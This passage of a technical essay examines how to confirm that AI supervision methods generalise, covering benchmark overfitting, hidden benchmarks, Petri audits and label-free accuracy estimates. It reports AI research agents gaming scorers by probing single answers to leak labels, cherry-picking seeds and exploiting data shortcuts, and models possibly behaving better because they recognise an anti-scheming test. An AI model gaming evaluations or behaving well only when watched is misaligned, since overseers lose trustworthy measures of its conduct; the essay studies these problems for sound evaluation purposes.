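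The judge's instructions are a bigger concern, because in the main test it had only to choose the more harmless response. An assistant that refused every request could do very well, and the results include no measure of helpfulness. Newer judges are much better on questions with a correct answer. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of JudgeBench. Having it judge the same responses for both harmlessness and helpfulness would be an inexpensive check, though its agreement with people on MT-Bench was only 1.7 points above GPT-4o's.

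The preference tests also don't show which part of RAVEN helped. RAVEN changes both the weight given to each supervisor and the training loss, and no published comparison uses DPO-R with the supervisors weighted equally. The results are compatible with a small benefit from RAVEN in preference training, but they don't show that it handles distribution shift better, or that any benefit comes from learning how much weight to give each supervisor.

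## Confirming a gain on tasks, models and audits not used to develop the method

Even a perfect rerun of the RAVEN experiments would cover only data sets that its developers had already used. Developers usually try a change and keep it if the OOD score rises. After enough rounds, the method suits that test, and the score becomes a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. This can happen even if nobody sees the test data or trains on it. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that once feedback from a test influences the choice of model, the model and the test set are no longer independent, so the usual margins of error don't apply directly.

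### What repeated scoring does to a test

Part of the inflation is luck with particular test items. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with 50 candidate models that are all about 86% accurate. The model with the best score on 200 test cases had a reported accuracy of 92.0%, but scored 86.0% in a single check on 200 untouched cases. Chance can explain the gap. At 86% accuracy, a score on 200 cases has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the best of 50 independent scores averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean, which is 5.5 points. With 5,000 cases, the expected inflation would be 1.1 points. Real candidates also make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation further.

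The rest of the gain comes from fitting the distribution used to choose the method. Suppose engineers choose among 50 supervision methods by their scores on scans from machine B. The winner probably copes well with the grain in B's images, and it will keep this advantage on new scans from B. Only scans from a third machine can show whether it copes with unfamiliar images in general.

Recent evidence about luck is fairly reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks to compare choosing settings on validation data with choosing them on the test set. Using the test set raised scores significantly, but the increase was often small compared with other sources of noise. The ranking of models hardly changed as long as all of them were treated the same way. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in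 *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents improve models on eight data sets, including one of human preferences. Even though some agents ran for several hundred rounds, their validation scores tracked scores on data they never saw.

Both studies drew their development and test data from the same distribution, so they don't measure fit to a distribution, which can matter far more. In the Colored MNIST comparison described earlier, tuning only one method on target labels would have created a false gain of 18 points.

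Luck can also be harmful. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that one existing framework for self-improving agents accepted 71 false improvements even with 10,000 evaluation examples. More detailed feedback can also make a benchmark easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi simulated a developer who deliberately exploits a benchmark by submitting thousands of random combinations of two language models and then merging the promising ones. When the developer saw only new records in the average score, it falsely came first in an average of 49% of trials across four benchmarks. When it also saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95%. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

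Tests of supervision methods usually have several scores, such as in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on several tasks. A sensible compromise is to show developers only one combined score while they work and publish all the separate scores at the end.

Bertran and colleagues also offer a simple check for overfitting. They compressed each agent's method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to validation scores. The fresh agent came close to or beat the original result in 38 of 41 cases. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Of the 102 resulting models, 38 were clearly overfitted. Fresh agents given prompts of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the results of any of those 38, and of six of the other 64. A developer of a supervision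 method could run the same check with a colleague or an AI agent. It won't catch a method that fits only one distribution, though, because an instruction that helps only on machine B can also be very short.

### The order of confirmation

It is easiest to interpret a failure if only one thing has changed, so the cheapest and narrowest change should come first:

| Step | What is new | What a failure suggests |
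|---|---|---|
| New items | Fresh examples from the same ID and OOD sources, and new seeds | The gain was partly luck |
| New tasks | The subject, the source of the data and the way people made the labels | The method exploits something peculiar to the development data |
| New models | The supervisor and the student, including much larger ones | The method needs an ability or a pattern of mistakes that other models lack |
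| Open-ended audits | Situations that an auditor invents during the test | The student behaves well only in the format of the earlier tests |

Before the first step, the developer should freeze the code and settings and decide how large a gain would count as success. The developer must also run plain training through the same steps, with the same allowance for adjusting settings on each new task. If the developer repairs the method after it fails a step, the data from that step become development data, and the repaired method must be tested on new data for that step.

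### Weak-to-strong methods found by AI agents

The study by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents invented weak-to-strong methods, covers three of these steps. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion, and every task was a choice between two labels:

| Task | Training and ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
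| Checking mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents took five days to reach a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four older methods and reached 0.23.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring unlimited times, and the score covered both the ID and the OOD data. Wen and colleagues therefore call their test set "a validation set with an OOD split". Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next one. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of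 work. Another defence is to report a new score only when it beats the old record by a clear margin. On a test of 5,000 questions, changing one answer shifts accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, so a margin of half a point would hide the change.

The agents also found shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could label solutions without using the supervisor. In coding, solutions came from several language models, and an agent could work out which model had written each solution and how reliable that model was. These shortcuts also worked on the OOD tests because the same patterns were present there. An OOD test reveals a shortcut only if the shift breaks it. If both hospitals in the radiology example send suspicious cases for a second scan, a student that only counts scans will pass a test on the new machine.

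Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Because mathematics and coding had so many shortcuts, the agents developed their methods on chat alone, and the researchers then moved two of the methods to the other tasks. They could adjust settings there but not change the method:

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
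|---|---|---|
| Best on chat (PGR 0.97) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method scored about half as high on coding as on chat, but still twice as high as the methods people had tuned. The coding result is better evidence of a gain than the 0.97, which is the highest of many scores on a test that guided the search. The second method relies heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

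The production model on which a method gained only half a point, within the noise, was Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary says that this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full post identifies a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat. It treats the supervisor's label as evidence to weigh against the untrained student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, the supervisor prefers B, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on pairs like this, whichever response is better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

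$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 61\%,$$

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the student had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be 42%, and the supervisor's label would stand.

Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result on Sonnet 4 to the untrained model's preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52% case. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-word choice, without reasoning first. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The trial also changed the model, the preference data and the training system at once, so any of these could be responsible. Running the method on the original chat data with a larger student would have been more informative.

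Some of the methods also need a stronger baseline than a single plain student. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 students and combined their predictions, so a fair baseline would combine the predictions of 16 plain students.

### Hidden benchmarks and open-ended audits

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also used audits in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to raise a small open model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples, and a further benchmark was hidden from them completely.

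For each of the ten failures, the method with the best development score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This result is clean because nobody had used the hidden benchmark to choose anything. The researchers then picked one method per failure for further tests, choosing the leading method with the highest hidden score. From that point, the hidden benchmark was a validation set, because the chosen method's score on it was partly a result of the choice.

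The remaining test used Petri, in which one language model invents a situation and converses with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Petri had not been used to make any choices about the methods. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For the larger models, the Petri results are again the stronger evidence, because the other comparison reused the hidden benchmark used to select the method.

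For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking by development score:

| Petri score | Untrained | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already showed nearly all the improvement, and the winners' higher development scores brought no clear further benefit in the audit. The benchmarks may be unable to induce more improvement, or such small models may be unable to become much safer without losing ability. The gains may also continue, but too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure. In any case, a lead over other good methods on the development benchmarks was weak evidence of safer behaviour elsewhere.

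Chen and colleagues also tried developing methods on one benchmark at a time. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark it was developed on. On two other benchmarks, it widened the gap by 12% and closed 2% of it, respectively. On InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection, it closed 69%. Someone who had confirmed the method on InjecAgent alone would have concluded that it worked in general.

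The hidden benchmarks also limit the claim, because Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same mechanism as the development benchmarks in a different setting. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so success on one is not evidence about the other. The Petri audits also test the same mechanism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. A second judge from another developer, or people reading a sample of the conversations, could reveal errors specific to that model.

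Confirming a gain should include checking for losses. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each of these tests had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. None of these drops was significant on its own, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell.

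### Tests that a model recognizes

An audit is less informative if the model can tell that it is being audited. This problem affected a large out-of-distribution test of alignment training, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published in September 2025. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. In this study, the principles forbade covert actions, such as withholding important information from the user. The test used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training data. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

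However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how much of the drop test recognition could explain. Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate $r$ otherwise. The measured rate is then $(1-a)\,r$. If the trained o3 recognized half of the tests, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean 0.8% in situations it took to be real, which is still a large improvement on 13%. If o3 recognized none of the tests before training, it would have to recognize about 97% of them afterward for recognition to explain the whole drop. However, nobody can measure $a$ reliably, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

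Chen and colleagues met the same problem when they used Petri for development. In two week-long runs, agents trained open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to improve their Petri scores on ten kinds of harm. The researchers rejected any model that showed more signs of recognizing the audit, or refused more harmless requests, than it had before training. With the smaller model, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap to a perfect score on the researchers' combined measure, but the trained model refused too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check closed 22%. The recognition check relies on what the judge can observe, so it can't rule out that a model recognized the audit without showing it.

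In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions and chosen among them by Petri score, so the 65% is a development score. A different auditing tool, or records of real use with the users' permission, could be used to test whether the gain holds.

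### When nobody can supply gold labels

All these confirmations need someone or something that can recognize a good result, and people may be unable to do that for the tasks that motivate much of this research. The main alternative is to argue from analogy. Clymer and colleagues do this with the GENIES shifts, and compare it to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. If training on simple mathematics problems leads a reward model to judge university-level problems correctly, the model is more likely to judge still harder tasks correctly too. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the shifts people can test resemble the ones they can't.

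An experimenter can partly test that resemblance by setting aside a third of the known shifts before developing a method, then checking whether gains on the remaining shifts predict gains on those set aside. If success on easy-to-hard mathematics and coding doesn't predict success on easy-to-hard medicine, there is little reason to expect it to predict success on tasks that nobody can check.

The analogy also has to hold between today's models and larger ones. Clymer and colleagues compared the accuracy of LLaMA-30B across the 69 shifts with that of smaller models after the same kind of fine-tuning:

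| Smaller model | Correlation with LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.95 |

The correlation weakens as the difference in size grows, and the largest model is only ten times the size of the smallest. Clymer and colleagues say it is unclear how far the pattern extends. The correlations also show only that shifts that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for a larger one. Even if two methods both had correlations of 0.95, the one that did better in small models could do worse in large ones. A developer of supervision methods would learn more from the correlation, across shifts, between one method's lead over another in small models and its lead in large ones.

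GENIES is also limited because a model can do well on every task by imitating human judgement. A method that encourages this would pass all the tests but might fail where human judgement is wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest adding tasks at which models already surpass people, such as predicting the next word of a text. These tasks have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's judgement.

Another approach is to estimate accuracy on the target data without labels, commonly from the model's confidence. Suppose a student is right on 80% of its gold-labelled source scans. The method finds the confidence level that 80% of those scans exceed, say 0.7. If only 65% of the scans from a new machine exceed 0.7, the method predicts 65% accuracy there.

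Besides the agreement method described earlier, Yu and colleagues tested nine others, including this one, with 1,444 trained models in ODP-Bench. These are the rank correlations between the predicted and the true order of the models for the confidence method, for the agreement method, and for one based on how widely the model separates its predicted classes:

| Data set | Shift | Confidence | Agreement | Separation |
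|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| FMoW | Later years, other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 |
| CheXpert | Patient group with the worst results | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 |

The confidence method works well on corrupted photographs and satellite images but is nearly useless on CheXpert's chest X-rays. The separation method does best on both medical data sets and worst on wildlife photographs. Each data set may have a method that works, but identifying it requires gold labels. A good rank correlation also doesn't show how accurate the best model is, since a method could rank ten students correctly when all ten are unsafe to use.

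Yu and colleagues suggest that the worst failures come from models that have learned a misleading clue and rely on it confidently. This is a serious weakness when testing supervision methods, because a student can learn this kind of mistake from its supervisor. If the radiologist always reads a harmless speck as a calcification, the student may confidently do the same, and the predicted accuracy will be high. The prediction is even worse if the confidence level was set with the radiologist's labels instead of biopsies, because it then estimates agreement with the radiologist.

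Language models may predict errors better. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, used them to predict where text classifiers would go wrong in 15 domains, including categories of Amazon reviews. These predictions ranked the domains more accurately than measures of how much the data had changed. The rankings were most reliable when accuracy differed a lot between domains and when the predicted errors matched the real ones. Two good supervision methods usually differ only slightly, though, and checking whether predicted errors match real ones requires gold labels.

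Label-free estimates are therefore more useful as warnings than as confirmation. A sharp fall in predicted accuracy on new data is a reason to investigate before using the student there. If predicted accuracy stays high, the student may be accurate or confidently wrong. In some fields, gold labels become available later. A patient's later scans may show whether a speck was a tumour, and a forecast can be scored after the event. A developer can store the student's predictions now and score them when the answers arrive, as long as nobody changes the method's record in the meantime.
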